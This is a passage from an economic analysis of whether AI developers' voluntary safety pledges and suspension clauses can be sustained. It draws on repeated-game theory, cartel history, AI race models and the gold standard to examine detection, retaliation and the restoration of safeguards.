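The right-hand side is still 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.665 if the rival notices after one period, so the pledge holds, but it falls to 0.665², or 0.442, if noticing takes two periods, and the pledge fails. Deviating is then worth about 9.6 to a developer, compared with about 9.0 for keeping the pledge, and the rival again has no harsher threat available.

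If a rival took two periods to notice a breach, the pledge would hold only with a discount factor of at least 0.71. The chance that the competition continues would have to be about 74%, compared with 53% if the rival noticed after one period and 89% if it noticed after four.

With a discount factor of 0.665, the pledge can hold only if a rival responds to a change within about 1.7 periods, or almost seven months if a period lasts four months. A rival that learned of a change in Anthropic's safeguards only from the next Risk Report, up to six months later, could still respond in time, but not if it needed two more months to confirm the evidence and act.

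### Retaliation when nobody has deviated

Cartels have a similar problem. A firm that secretly sells more than its share gains at the others' expense, and they may see only that the market has weakened. In Friedman's model of collusion, firms can recognize a deviation with certainty, so no firm deviates or has to punish another. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what firms can do without that certainty.

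Their firms can see the market price but not one another's output. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict their output as long as the price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, they all compete normally for a set number of periods and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a period of competition more likely. If the trigger is suitable and the competition lasts long enough, overproducing does not pay, so no firm does it.

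The firms still end up punishing one another. Sooner or later weak demand pushes the price below the trigger, and everyone competes for a while, although each firm can work out that nobody cheated. They have to respond to the low price anyway, because if they expected to ignore low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all do it.

The same reasoning applies to safety pledges. Suppose that whenever both developers keep their pledges, there is a chance q of a false alarm, a signal that one has deviated when it has not. If one of them does relax, the chance of an alarm in that period is h, the detection rate. After any alarm, both relax permanently. Keeping the pledge gives each developer c − p more per period than relaxing together, and this advantage lasts until the competition ends or a false alarm occurs. Its value today is

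G = (c − p)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

A developer that relaxes for one period gains d − c and raises the chance of losing this advantage from the next period on by h − q. It does at least as well by keeping its pledge if

d − c ≤ δ(h − q)G.

If the chance of a false alarm is 10% per period, G is about 4.98 in the example. The condition becomes 2 ≤ 0.665 × (h − 0.10) × 4.98, so the detection rate h must be at least about 70%, compared with 50% without false alarms, even though retaliation is permanent.

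In the example, each additional percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by two points. One point is needed because a developer that keeps the pledge may still face retaliation, and the other because a pledge that may end by accident is worth less. Once false alarms reach about 25% per period, even perfect detection cannot sustain the pledge.

Shorter retaliation does less damage after a false alarm but also deters less. The table gives the lowest detection rate that sustains the pledge, assuming the developers ignore further signals until the retaliation ends.

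| Length of retaliation | No false alarms | 5% per period | 10% per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 90% | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 3 periods | 71% | 81% | 91% |
| Permanent | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Two periods of retaliation are barely enough to sustain the pledge when rivals can see everything, and they are not enough if there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. Developers therefore need longer retaliation when their evidence is poor, which is also when they are most likely to retaliate by mistake. With permanent retaliation and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the pledge is worth about 8.0 to each developer at the outset instead of 9.0. There is also about a 19% chance that they will retaliate before the competition ends, even though neither has broken its pledge.

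Watching more developers makes a false alarm more likely. If each of two developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly appearing to deviate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. With five developers, it is about 23%. If any alarm set off general retaliation, the required detection rate with five developers would be about 96%, even if the payoffs were the same as with two.

Developers can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. OpenAI's clause, for example, requires it to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done. But a stricter standard also misses more deviations. Suppose a strict standard produces false alarms in 1% of periods and catches 40% of deviations, while a looser one produces them in 10% and catches 80%. The pledge holds under the looser standard but fails under the strict one, which would have to catch about 52% of deviations to sustain it. A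 standard of proof that is fair to an accused company may therefore catch too few deviations to deter it.

Developers can sustain a less ambitious pledge with worse information, though it gives them less benefit than a stronger one. Green and Porter cite a result by Porter that a cartel can do best by giving up some profit in normal times, so that it needs fewer or shorter price wars. Suppose the developers promise somewhat weaker safeguards, so that each gets 2.8 when both keep the pledge and 4 when it relaxes alone. With false alarms at 10%, the required detection rate falls from about 70% to 50%.

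Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they all know when a spell of competition has begun and when it will end. AI developers often lack such a shared signal. One developer might act on a leak that only it has received. If it relaxes in response, a rival sees no cause for the change and may retaliate. The public acknowledgment in OpenAI's clause would help, because competitors would know that OpenAI regarded its change as a response. But unless OpenAI also published its evidence, they could still doubt that anyone had relaxed first.

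### The railway cartel

Green and Porter suggested that their theory fitted the American rail freight industry of the 1880s. The industry's grain-carrying cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, operated legally and set both rates and market shares. Rotemberg and Saloner attributed its price wars to busy years.

*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between collusion and competition, or whether changes in supply and demand alone could explain their prices. The estimates pointed to switching. According to *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013), they imply that the cartel was stable in 246 of 328 weeks. Reports from the time in the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* suggest only 203, so even in hindsight it is hard to say exactly when the railroads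 were cooperating.

The pattern is close to a numerical example of Green and Porter's, in which a normal week has a 2.5% chance of setting off ten weeks of competition, so this happens about once a year. The railroads also returned to collusion after each of the cartel's price wars, as the theory requires.

Porter's finding leaves open what set off the price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's theory with Rotemberg and Saloner's and found some support for the former. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he tested four possible signs of cheating, such as one railroad carrying an unusually large share of the grain, and found little evidence that any of them triggered price wars, though unexpected changes in demand seemed to. Using grain price data, Mariuzzo and Walsh also found that price wars followed mistaken expectations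 about New York prices, so the railroads seem to have punished one another largely because of bad luck in the market.

Other factors could explain part of the pattern. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the cartel also cut its rates as the spring opening of the Great Lakes approached, when ships would again compete for grain. The entry of new railroads mattered too. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) points to the railroads' large debts, and notes that a cartel of express carriers, which were all creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. The evidence for Green and Porter's theory is decent, but it does not rule out ordinary commercial reasons for many of the price cuts.

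The railroads also had better information than AI developers do. They sold much the same service and had official rates and weekly shipment figures. A developer has no comparable weekly measure of how carefully a rival trains its models.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed many studies and found that successful cartels tend to invest in monitoring, for example through joint sales agencies or regular reports to one another, and avoid relying on costly price wars. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s had independent Swiss auditors check their reported sales. The survey also found that cartels failed more often because of new entrants and bargaining problems than because of cheating. Its sources are not a random sample, since many cartels are secret and prosecutors choose which ones come to light. Still, the findings give developers a reason to spend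 more effort on showing each other their safeguards than on devising harsher threats.

### Seeing safeguards and seeing capability

However, more information about the capabilities of a rival's models can reduce safety. A developer that learns a competitor is close behind may cut its safeguards to stay ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this effect. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, so more safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's hostility to the rival. At the highest hostility in the model, e = 1, a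 rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. The table below gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Hostility e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
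|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both capabilities are public, the gap between them limits how careful the leader can be. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap. At the highest hostility, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it would do this whenever the leader's safety level was higher than the gap. The leader therefore chooses a level no higher than the gap. If the gap is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

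A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. But such a team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which becomes unlikely as μ grows, so the private-information case is safer than the public one in the second and third rows. The safest case is the one where teams do not know even their own capability and so cannot adjust their safety to it.

The last row shows that the ranking of public and private information can reverse. With moderate hostility and a low μ, the teams are safer when they know both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing more information in such races and keeping it secret when hostility or the importance of capability is higher. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

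The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. In its model, how much a lead raises the chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 62% of the time if the decisiveness parameter is 1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 10.

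States that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if the gap is large, but cut safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. As an example of harmful ignorance, they note that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped push the United States to develop the atomic bomb quickly. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

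A large gap isn't always reassuring either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival states, a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize that work as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

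In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the teams race once and cannot respond later to one another's safeguards, so the result is not a reason to hide safeguards. A trigger strategy requires developers to see whether rivals have kept their pledges, and in a close and decisive race they might do best to reveal their safeguards but not their models' capabilities.

The existing pledges make that separation difficult, because OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's commitment to hold back when it is in the lead both depend partly on what rivals' models can do. System cards also explain why a model needs particular safeguards by describing its capabilities. When Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, competitors learned something about how fast it was progressing but nothing new about its safeguards. An evaluator working inside a company could see both and report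 only on the safeguards, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

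## How a developer can retaliate, and whether it would

So far, retaliation has meant that a developer drops its own safeguards as completely as its rival did. The clauses in developers' own pledges may not let them go that far, and they can also respond in other ways. A response deters a rival from relaxing its safeguards only if it would hurt the rival enough and the developer would still choose to carry it out after the rival had relaxed them.

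In the two-developer example, a developer gains 2 by relaxing alone for one period. If retaliation starts in the next period and never ends, a loss of 1 per period has a present value of 0.665/(1 − 0.665), or about 1.985. To offset the gain, the developer must therefore lose at least 2/1.985, or about 1.01, in every later period, lowering its payoff from 3 to 1.99 or less. If retaliation lasts only three periods, the loss must be at least 1.43 per period, and if it lasts two, at least 1.81.

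### The available responses

A developer that relaxes in turn wins back business that the deviator took from it. In the example, this lowers the deviator's payoff from 5 to 1 and raises the retaliator's from 0 to 1, so the retaliator benefits from responding. The response harms the public and any developers that have kept their pledges, because two developers are now careless instead of one.

A developer can instead release its next model early. The rival that relaxed its safeguards then has to compete with a newer model, while the developer loses testing time and accepts a higher risk of an accident. Customers may benefit, but the public is exposed to a less thoroughly tested model. An early release is also harder to reverse than a weaker filter, since people will already have built on the new model.

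A developer that retaliates by speeding up may be too late to erase the deviator's lead. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, L. Both firms are supposed to advance at the speed of safety research, g, a fraction of their top speed. A firm that secretly races until its rival notices gains a lead of L × (1 − g), and the rival cannot close the gap if both then race. With a lag of six months and safety research at half of top speed, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the threat of a race keeps firms from racing only if the lag is short enough.

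Developers can also withhold what they provide each other, such as warnings about attacks, tests of each other's models, or paid access to their own models. Cutting off paid access hurts a deviator that depends on it, but the retaliator loses revenue, and the deviator may find another supplier. Ending cooperation on safety could be worse for the public, because a developer that had just weakened its safeguards would also learn less about how attackers get around them. Several developers acting together could hurt a deviator far more than one could, although antitrust law may restrict such coordination.

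A developer gives up little by publicly criticizing a rival, so it can easily make the threat credible, and the public learns something if the accusation is true. The harm to the rival depends on how customers, staff and governments respond, and they may discount an accusation from a competitor. The accuser also invites scrutiny of its own safeguards.

Hiring the deviator's staff and winning its customers benefit the retaliator directly. But competitors already try to do both, so only the extra losses that follow a deviation count as retaliation. The public gains if people move to a more careful company. However, the employees most likely to leave over a broken pledge are probably those who would have argued for restoring it.

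If the retaliator keeps its own safeguards, its other penalties have to be harsh. The deviator still gets 5 in each period, 2 more than before, and each penalty comes one period after the gain it is meant to offset. The penalties must therefore total at least 2/0.665, or about 3.01, per period, which is slightly more than a developer's whole payoff when both keep their pledges. Large customers or essential suppliers would probably have to take part to impose penalties of that size.

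### Relaxing within the limits of a clause

OpenAI's clause lets it relax only to a limited extent when a rival does, because the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and must leave OpenAI more protective than the rival. The table shows how much a partial response achieves in the example, assuming that the deviator stays fully relaxed and that payoffs change in proportion to how far the retaliator relaxes. Keeping the pledge is worth about 9.0.

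| How far the retaliator relaxes | Deviator's payoff per period | Retaliator's payoff per period | Total value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 0 | 14.9 |
| Halfway | 3 | 0.5 | 11.0 |
| Three quarters | 2 | 0.75 | 9.0 |
| Fully | 1 | 1 | 7.0 |

If the retaliator relaxes only halfway, the deviator's payoff returns to the 3 it had before, so the deviator keeps everything it gained in the first period. The retaliator has to relax slightly more than three quarters of the way before deviating stops being worthwhile.

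OpenAI might be able to relax that far and still be more protective than a rival that had dropped almost everything. The limit on added risk is probably the tighter one, because an adjustment that barely makes OpenAI's models more dangerous may not take much business from the rival. It could if the relaxed safeguard was expensive but prevented little harm, such as a filter that also refused many harmless requests. But OpenAI would have reason to revise its pledge and drop a safeguard like that anyway.

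A mild adjustment could still help deter deviation. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards halfway and this cut the deviator's payoff to 3, other penalties would need to reduce that payoff by only another 1.01 per period, instead of the 3.01 needed if OpenAI kept all its safeguards.

One reply is that OpenAI never meant the clause to deter anyone. This seems the better reading, because the framework's argument about marginal risk justifies adjusting whether or not the rival cares. On this view the clause is a kind of insurance, and it helps that the clause is mild, because it can limit OpenAI's losses without adding much danger.

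Insurance also makes it easier to adopt a pledge. Suppose the rival either follows a trigger strategy or relaxes all the time. A developer that could never respond would need to be about 60% confident that its rival was following a trigger strategy for keeping its own pledge to be worthwhile. The required confidence would fall to about 50% if the developer could relax halfway from the second period on, and to 34% if it could relax fully.

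But this insurance gives the rival no reason to keep its own pledge, so the rival's restraint would have to rest on something else.

### When the threat is empty

A developer in the example relaxes in turn because it would rather get 1 than 0. Suppose instead that it expects a serious accident if both relax, which lowers its payoff to −1. It would then rather keep its pledge alone and get 0. A rival that foresaw this could relax in every period and get 5 each time, because the developer's threat to relax in turn would not be credible.

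Permanent relaxation therefore works as a threat only if the payoff when both relax is between 0 and about 2. If the payoff is higher, the deviator does not lose enough, and if it is lower, the retaliator will not follow through.

In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han used in their experiment, the threat of retaliation fails when the danger is small. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 each over the whole race. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − r), where r is the highest level that the private risk can reach. When r is 10%, that is about 61, so an opponent who answers Unsafe with Unsafe throughout leaves both players better off than if both had played Safe. The two totals are equal when r is about 13%. When r is 60%, two Unsafe players can expect only about 27 each, so retaliation is a real punishment.

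Fudenberg and Koh model the case where the danger is large. If a firm's rival is racing, each unit of capability the firm gives up reduces its profit in proportion to α, the rate at which its own progress raises profit. It also lowers the accumulated risk of disaster by at most λ/(1 − g), where λ is the highest rate at which disaster can strike. Racing is therefore the firm's best reply if λ is below (1 − g)α.

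In one illustration, α is 2 and g is one half, so the cutoff is 1, and the effective risk from racing is 0.9. If its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3448, relative to its initial profit, by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing down first. Its threat to race is therefore credible, but racing immediately yields only about 1.5% more. When the effective risk is above the cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down, at least briefly, so a threat to race regardless is not credible.

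In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can hold even when this threat is not credible. When risk is high, each of two firms can keep pace with safety research whatever the other has done, because racing ahead alone would expose it to the disaster. The developer with a payoff of −1 is in a worse position, because its rival still gets 5 by relaxing alone. So a danger large enough to make retaliation not credible protects a pledge only if it also threatens a developer that relaxes alone.

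If a developer publicly stresses the risk of losing control of AI, its rivals have reason to doubt that it would retaliate by taking that risk. They may find retaliation more believable when the safeguard the developer would suspend protects against smaller harms.

A short punishment could in principle still work when both relaxing gives −1. A developer that deviated and expected one period of this punishment would lose 4 × 0.665, or 2.66, more than its gain of 2. Its rival would accept −1 for one period if refusing meant the punishment started again. But both would be better off skipping the punishment, so each might doubt that the other would insist on it.

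### Overlooking a deviation

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players would carry out a threat that hurts both sides, even when neither would back out of it alone. Suppose developer A deviates. Developer B could propose that they overlook this and return to the pledge, and A would agree, because each would then get 3 per period instead of 1. But if A expects this offer, the threat won't deter it, because it can take the 5 from deviating, be forgiven and do the same again later.

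A continuation of an equilibrium is what the equilibrium prescribes from some point on, given what has happened so far. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never all gain by switching from one of its continuations to another. An equilibrium that punishes deviation with permanent mutual relaxation fails this test, because both developers would rather continue as if nobody had deviated.

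A punishment can survive renegotiation if it benefits the victim. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player that broke the agreement can go back to cooperating while the victim defects for a set time, and then both cooperate. The victim gets its highest payoff during the punishment, so it has no reason to waive it. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that mutual cooperation can survive renegotiation at any discount factor at which ordinary threats sustain it.

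In the example, A would restore its safeguards after deviating and keep them for two periods while B relaxed. A would get 0 in each of those periods and B would get 5. One period would be slightly too short, because A would lose 3 × 0.665, or 1.995, after gaining 2 by deviating. Three periods would be too long, because A would do better to relax in every period, even if B never returned to the pledge. This punishment is also safer for the public than mutual retaliation, because only one developer relaxes at a time.

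OpenAI's clause seems to rule out relaxing safeguards in retaliation after the rival has restored its own. OpenAI would no longer have grounds for an adjustment, and it could stay more protective than the rival only by keeping full safeguards. The rival would have to make amends in another way, perhaps by delaying a release or sharing safety tools.

Renegotiation makes unequal arrangements harder to sustain. When two patient firms compete on price and customers buy from whichever is cheaper, Farrell and Maskin find that each must get at least about 32% of the collusive profit for full collusion to survive. When the firms choose quantities instead, just over one ninth is enough. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in the general proof and corrects it by slightly strengthening the conditions. The two-period punishment above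 does not depend on that proof, because one can check each developer's incentives directly.

The theory also covers only two players. Farrell and Maskin doubt that it is adequate for more, because some players could renegotiate without the others. If one of four developers deviated, two of the others might forgive it, perhaps because they depended on it as a customer, while the third still wanted to punish it.

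Renegotiation is less of a problem in work by Peter DeMarzo that Farrell and Maskin describe. In it, a strong social norm backs the original agreement, so any player can insist on returning to its terms. Two patient players can then sustain as much cooperation as they could if renegotiation were impossible. A published pledge might work partly like such a norm if staff and customers expected the company to follow its text. But if the text only permits retaliation, they can't cite it to insist that the company retaliate.

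An experiment also suggests that talking after a deviation need not undermine cooperation. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had people play a game in which they could sustain cooperation if they all expected cheating to be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective messages, though promises also helped. Letting players renegotiate made collusion easier, contrary to some of the theory. If this carries over to AI developers, they should say plainly how they would respond to a deviation.

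### Punishment by peers and by an institution

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares punishment by a competitor with punishment by an outside institution. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Safe development costs more and proceeds at speed 1, while Unsafe development is faster, at 1.5 in the main examples. An Unsafe developer may lose everything in a disaster, with a probability that differs from race to race. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more.

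Two Unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two Safe ones, so they earn more on average when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, that is, when the risk is below about 33%. But a developer that is Unsafe alone wins the whole prize, so developers favor Unsafe until the risk reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers move toward Unsafe even though they would earn more if all were Safe.

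| Risk of disaster | What earns the developers more as a group | What they do without punishment | What prevails with voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe, without a commitment |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Safe, with commitments and punishment at lower risks and often without them at higher ones |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe, mostly without commitments |

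Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers commit to being Safe before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that declines can be Unsafe without punishment. Punishment slows a developer that commits and then breaks its word. It also slows the competitor if the competitor, rather than an institution outside the race, does the punishing.

Peer punishment works best when it slows the punisher only a little. In the favorable case, the violator loses 1 unit of speed and the punisher loses 0.3. In the less favorable case, each loses 1, which would halt a punisher that had been developing safely. Some developers then make commitments and break them, and Unsafe development is more common between 33% and 78%. Another weakness is that a developer can keep its own commitment but leave the punishing to others, since punishing would slow it down.

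Han and colleagues find similar results when an institution does the punishing. Voluntary commitments increase safety at intermediate risk without suppressing Unsafe development where it earns the developers more. If the institution instead punishes every Unsafe developer, it also discourages Unsafe development when risk is low. Halving the penalty reduces that effect but makes the institution less effective at intermediate risk.

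The comparison gives some support to the idea that competitors can replace an institution as enforcers if they can punish a violator without losing much themselves. But the punishment in the model directly slows the violator, and relaxing one's own safety measures in response does not. Losing access to a supplier or key staff would be closer to the model's punishment. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the violator's public reputation. They also expect legal contracts to enforce commitments, but developers would then no longer be relying only on each other.

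Some developers in the model also always punish violators, without deciding after a violation whether punishing is still worthwhile. The model counts only the developers' own earnings as the collective benefit. If it also counted harm to the public, Unsafe development would be best for everyone over a smaller range of risks, or possibly none.

One of the model's strategies resembles a suspension clause. Developers that follow it are Safe with a competitor that commits to being Safe and Unsafe with one that does not, and they punish any that break that commitment. This strategy becomes the most common at lower-to-intermediate risk. An uncommitted Unsafe developer cannot easily beat its followers to the prize, because they are Unsafe in response.

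### How the sugar refiners answered cheating

Real competitors have sometimes responded to cheating much more mildly than these theories recommend. *Rules, communication, and collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) studies the Sugar Institute, a trade association through which American sugar refiners colluded in the late 1920s and the 1930s. The refiners raised prices by standardizing their business practices, which made price cuts easier to detect. At their meetings they interpreted and adapted the agreement, kept innocent actions from being mistaken for cheating, and decided whether anyone had cheated.

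Unlike the firms in Friedman's and in Green and Porter's models, some refiners cheated. The others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of their contracts with selling agents. They seem to have worked harder to establish what had happened than to make the punishment severe.

The refiners' transparency may help explain why mild retaliation was enough to keep the arrangement going. The less a deviator gains before its rivals respond, the less harm is needed to deter it, in direct proportion. In the example, if a rival noticed so quickly that the deviator gained only 0.5 instead of 2, a permanent loss of about 0.25 per period, rather than 1.01, would deter the deviation. AI developers might be able to notice that quickly when a rival weakens the filters on a released model. A mild response would do little to deter a developer from secretly shortening a delay in training, because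 rivals would notice much later.

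## Returning to the pledge after a suspension

A suspension clause preserves a safety pledge only if the developer restores its safeguards afterwards. The earlier calculations assumed that it does so at no cost as soon as the pressure or the retaliation ends. In practice, the developer has to rebuild its safeguards after the suspension has already served its purpose. Rivals can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise to restore them.

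### A promise that gets harder to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Bordo and Kydland (1992, journal version 1995), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, apply this idea to governments that borrow in wartime. A government can borrow on better terms if lenders expect repayment. Once it has spent the money, repaying means raising taxes, so defaulting looks better. Bordo and Kydland cite a model by the economist Edward Prescott in which a government that cannot bind itself always defaults, so its debt is worthless from the start.

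A developer that suspends its safety pledge in order to win customers is in a similar position. By the time it is due to restore its safeguards, it already has the customers, and its only remaining reason to restore them is the effect on what its rivals do next.

Suppose that developers A and B have both suspended their pledges and are due to return in the same period, and that restoring safeguards costs each of them a one-off amount K. If A expects B to return, returning is worth about 9.0 − K to A. Staying relaxed is worth about 7.0, like any other deviation that brings permanent retaliation. A therefore returns only if K is less than 1.97, which is about two thirds of what it earns in one period when both keep the pledge. In the earlier notation, the condition is

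K ≤ δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) − (d − c),

or the loss from permanent retaliation (3.97) minus the gain from relaxing alone (2).

Developer A must also trust B to return. If only A returns, it gets 0 for a period before it can relax again. A's confidence that B will return must therefore be at least (1 + K)/2.97.

| Cost of restoring safeguards | Confidence needed that the rival will return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
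| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 84% |

Frequent suspensions lower the maximum cost a developer will accept, because the pledge is worth less and the developer expects to incur the cost repeatedly. If one period in five is high-pressure, this maximum falls from 1.97 to about 0.97.

### What an AI developer would have to rebuild

A filter on dangerous requests is probably the easiest safeguard to restore, since the developer can keep the software and switch it back on. A safety testing team is harder to restore, because a developer that dismissed its testers or moved them to product work would have to recruit and train replacements, and some of its former testers might be working for a rival.

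Some customers who have become used to looser terms will leave when the developer starts refusing their requests again, and this loss is lasting. If each developer got 2.5 per period instead of 3 after both returned, the largest one-off cost that either would accept to return would fall from 1.97 to 0.48. If they got less than about 2.34, neither would return even if restoring the safeguards cost nothing.

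Some steps cannot be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and run the model without the developer's filters. The developer can then return to its pledge only for later models. A rival's published weights could also prolong a suspension under OpenAI's clause. The rival cannot add safeguards to copies it no longer controls, so the clause, read literally, might allow the suspension to last until the rival's model is obsolete.

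A long suspension can also change what the industry considers normal. If most developers went a year without a safeguard and no disaster followed, investors and staff would ask why their company needed it. Weaker practice at other companies could also lower the standard OpenAI returns to, because its Safety Advisory Group takes their models into account.

These costs probably grow the longer a suspension lasts. If the cost of restoring safeguards rose by 0.5 per period, a developer in the example would return to the pledge after three periods, when the cost was 1.5, but not after four, when it was 2. A temporary suspension could therefore become permanent without anyone planning it.

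### The gold standard as a rule with an exception

Governments on the gold standard faced the same problem for more than a century. Each government fixed the price of gold in its own currency and let anyone exchange paper money for gold at that price, which limited how much paper money it could issue. Bordo and Kydland argue that the leading countries treated the standard as a contingent rule. In a major war, a government could stop exchanging paper money for gold and print more to help pay for the fighting, on the understanding that it would later return to gold at the old price.

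In the formal version of the rule, a country leaves the gold standard when a war starts and returns a fixed time after it ends, the same for every war. The rule allows this delay because restoring the old price of gold usually requires the government to withdraw paper money, which pushes prices down and makes debts harder to repay. A government that postpones its return beyond the delay has broken the rule.

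| Country | Off gold | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1797–1821 | At the old price |
| United States | 1862–1878 | At the old price |
| Britain | 1914–1925 | At the old price; left gold again in 1931 |
| France | 1914–1928 | At a much lower value of the franc; left gold again in 1936 |
| Italy | 1894–1927 | At a lower value of the lira |

Britain's first suspension began on 26 February 1797, after a run on country banks amid the threat of a French invasion had drained the Bank of England's gold. The government allowed the Bank to stop redeeming its notes for gold and recommended that it start again by 24 June, but the suspension lasted 24 years.

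As the war continued, the Bank lent freely to the government, the pound lost value abroad, and the Bank repeatedly asked for more time. In 1810 a parliamentary committee recommended returning at the old price in two years, even if the war was still on, but the government opposed a return in wartime. After the fighting ended in 1815, the authorities tried to set a date in 1816 and again in 1818, and each time the Bank asked for a postponement because exchange rates were unfavorable.

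Parliament finally set a timetable in July 1819 with Peel's Act. The Bank would begin redeeming notes in February 1820, at first only for gold bars and on worse terms than before the war, and would redeem them in full by May 1823. The government would pay off debt it owed the Bank, and the Bank would reduce the number of notes in circulation. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers, who suffered from falling prices, wanted Britain to return to gold with the pound at a lower value. They failed, and Britain was fully back on gold in 1821, ahead of schedule.

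Bordo and Kydland regard the postponements after 1815 as departures from the rule, and think each one gave the public reason to doubt the government's intentions. They also mention a possible defense, that the war did not really end until 1818, when France had paid reparations and the Allied occupation was over. Even a condition as plain as "the end of the war" could therefore be dated to either 1815 or 1818.

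The United States came closer to never returning to gold. During the Civil War the federal government issued paper notes, called greenbacks, on the presumption that it would one day exchange them for gold, but it set no date. Congress began withdrawing the notes in 1866 and stopped in 1868, after falling prices caused an outcry. After years of reversals, an outgoing Congress passed the Resumption Act in 1875 by a majority of one. The act set the return for 1 January 1879. One candidate in the 1876 presidential election opposed the return. Rutherford Hayes, who supported it, won by a single electoral vote, though Bordo and Kydland cite a historian who thinks that his main opponent would have changed only the date. The country returned to gold on the day the act had set.

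Returns after the First World War were less successful. Britain returned to gold at the prewar price in April 1925, after a painful deflation, and abandoned it six years later. France had also intended to return at the old price, but after rapid postwar inflation it settled for a much cheaper franc in 1928. The United States broke the rule without a war in 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar to push prices up. He raised the price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35.

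A country that returns to gold at a lower value is like a developer that restores a weaker pledge than the one it suspended. Bordo and Kydland argue that such a change does little harm if people accept that new information justified it, and more harm the more they suspect an excuse. A developer that came back with weaker safeguards could say it had learned which of the old ones were unnecessary. Rivals would find this hard to check, and the developer would have an obvious interest in saying it.

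### Why people believed the promise, and how much they did

Several features made the promise to return to gold credible. It was simple, and its main exception was for a major war, which everyone could see. Once a country had returned, anyone could check by taking a note to the bank and asking for gold. Some countries also made their gold laws hard to change. In Sweden before 1914, parliament could alter them only by passing the same change twice, with an election in between.

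Governments also expected to borrow again. Britain financed about 40% of its spending on the wars with France from 1793 to 1815 with bonds, compared with 64% in the First World War. Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain's return to gold in 1821 may have made the later borrowing possible. But the United States had also kept its promise to return to gold after the Civil War, and it did not finance a larger share of its spending with debt and new money in the First World War than in the Civil War.

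Politics mattered too. Bordo and Kydland point out that few people could vote in Britain in 1821, which limited the influence of those who would have gained from a cheaper pound. In the United States, where more people could vote, opponents of a return nearly won. A company is like Britain in that few people decide, but those few may be the ones who gain from keeping the pledge suspended.

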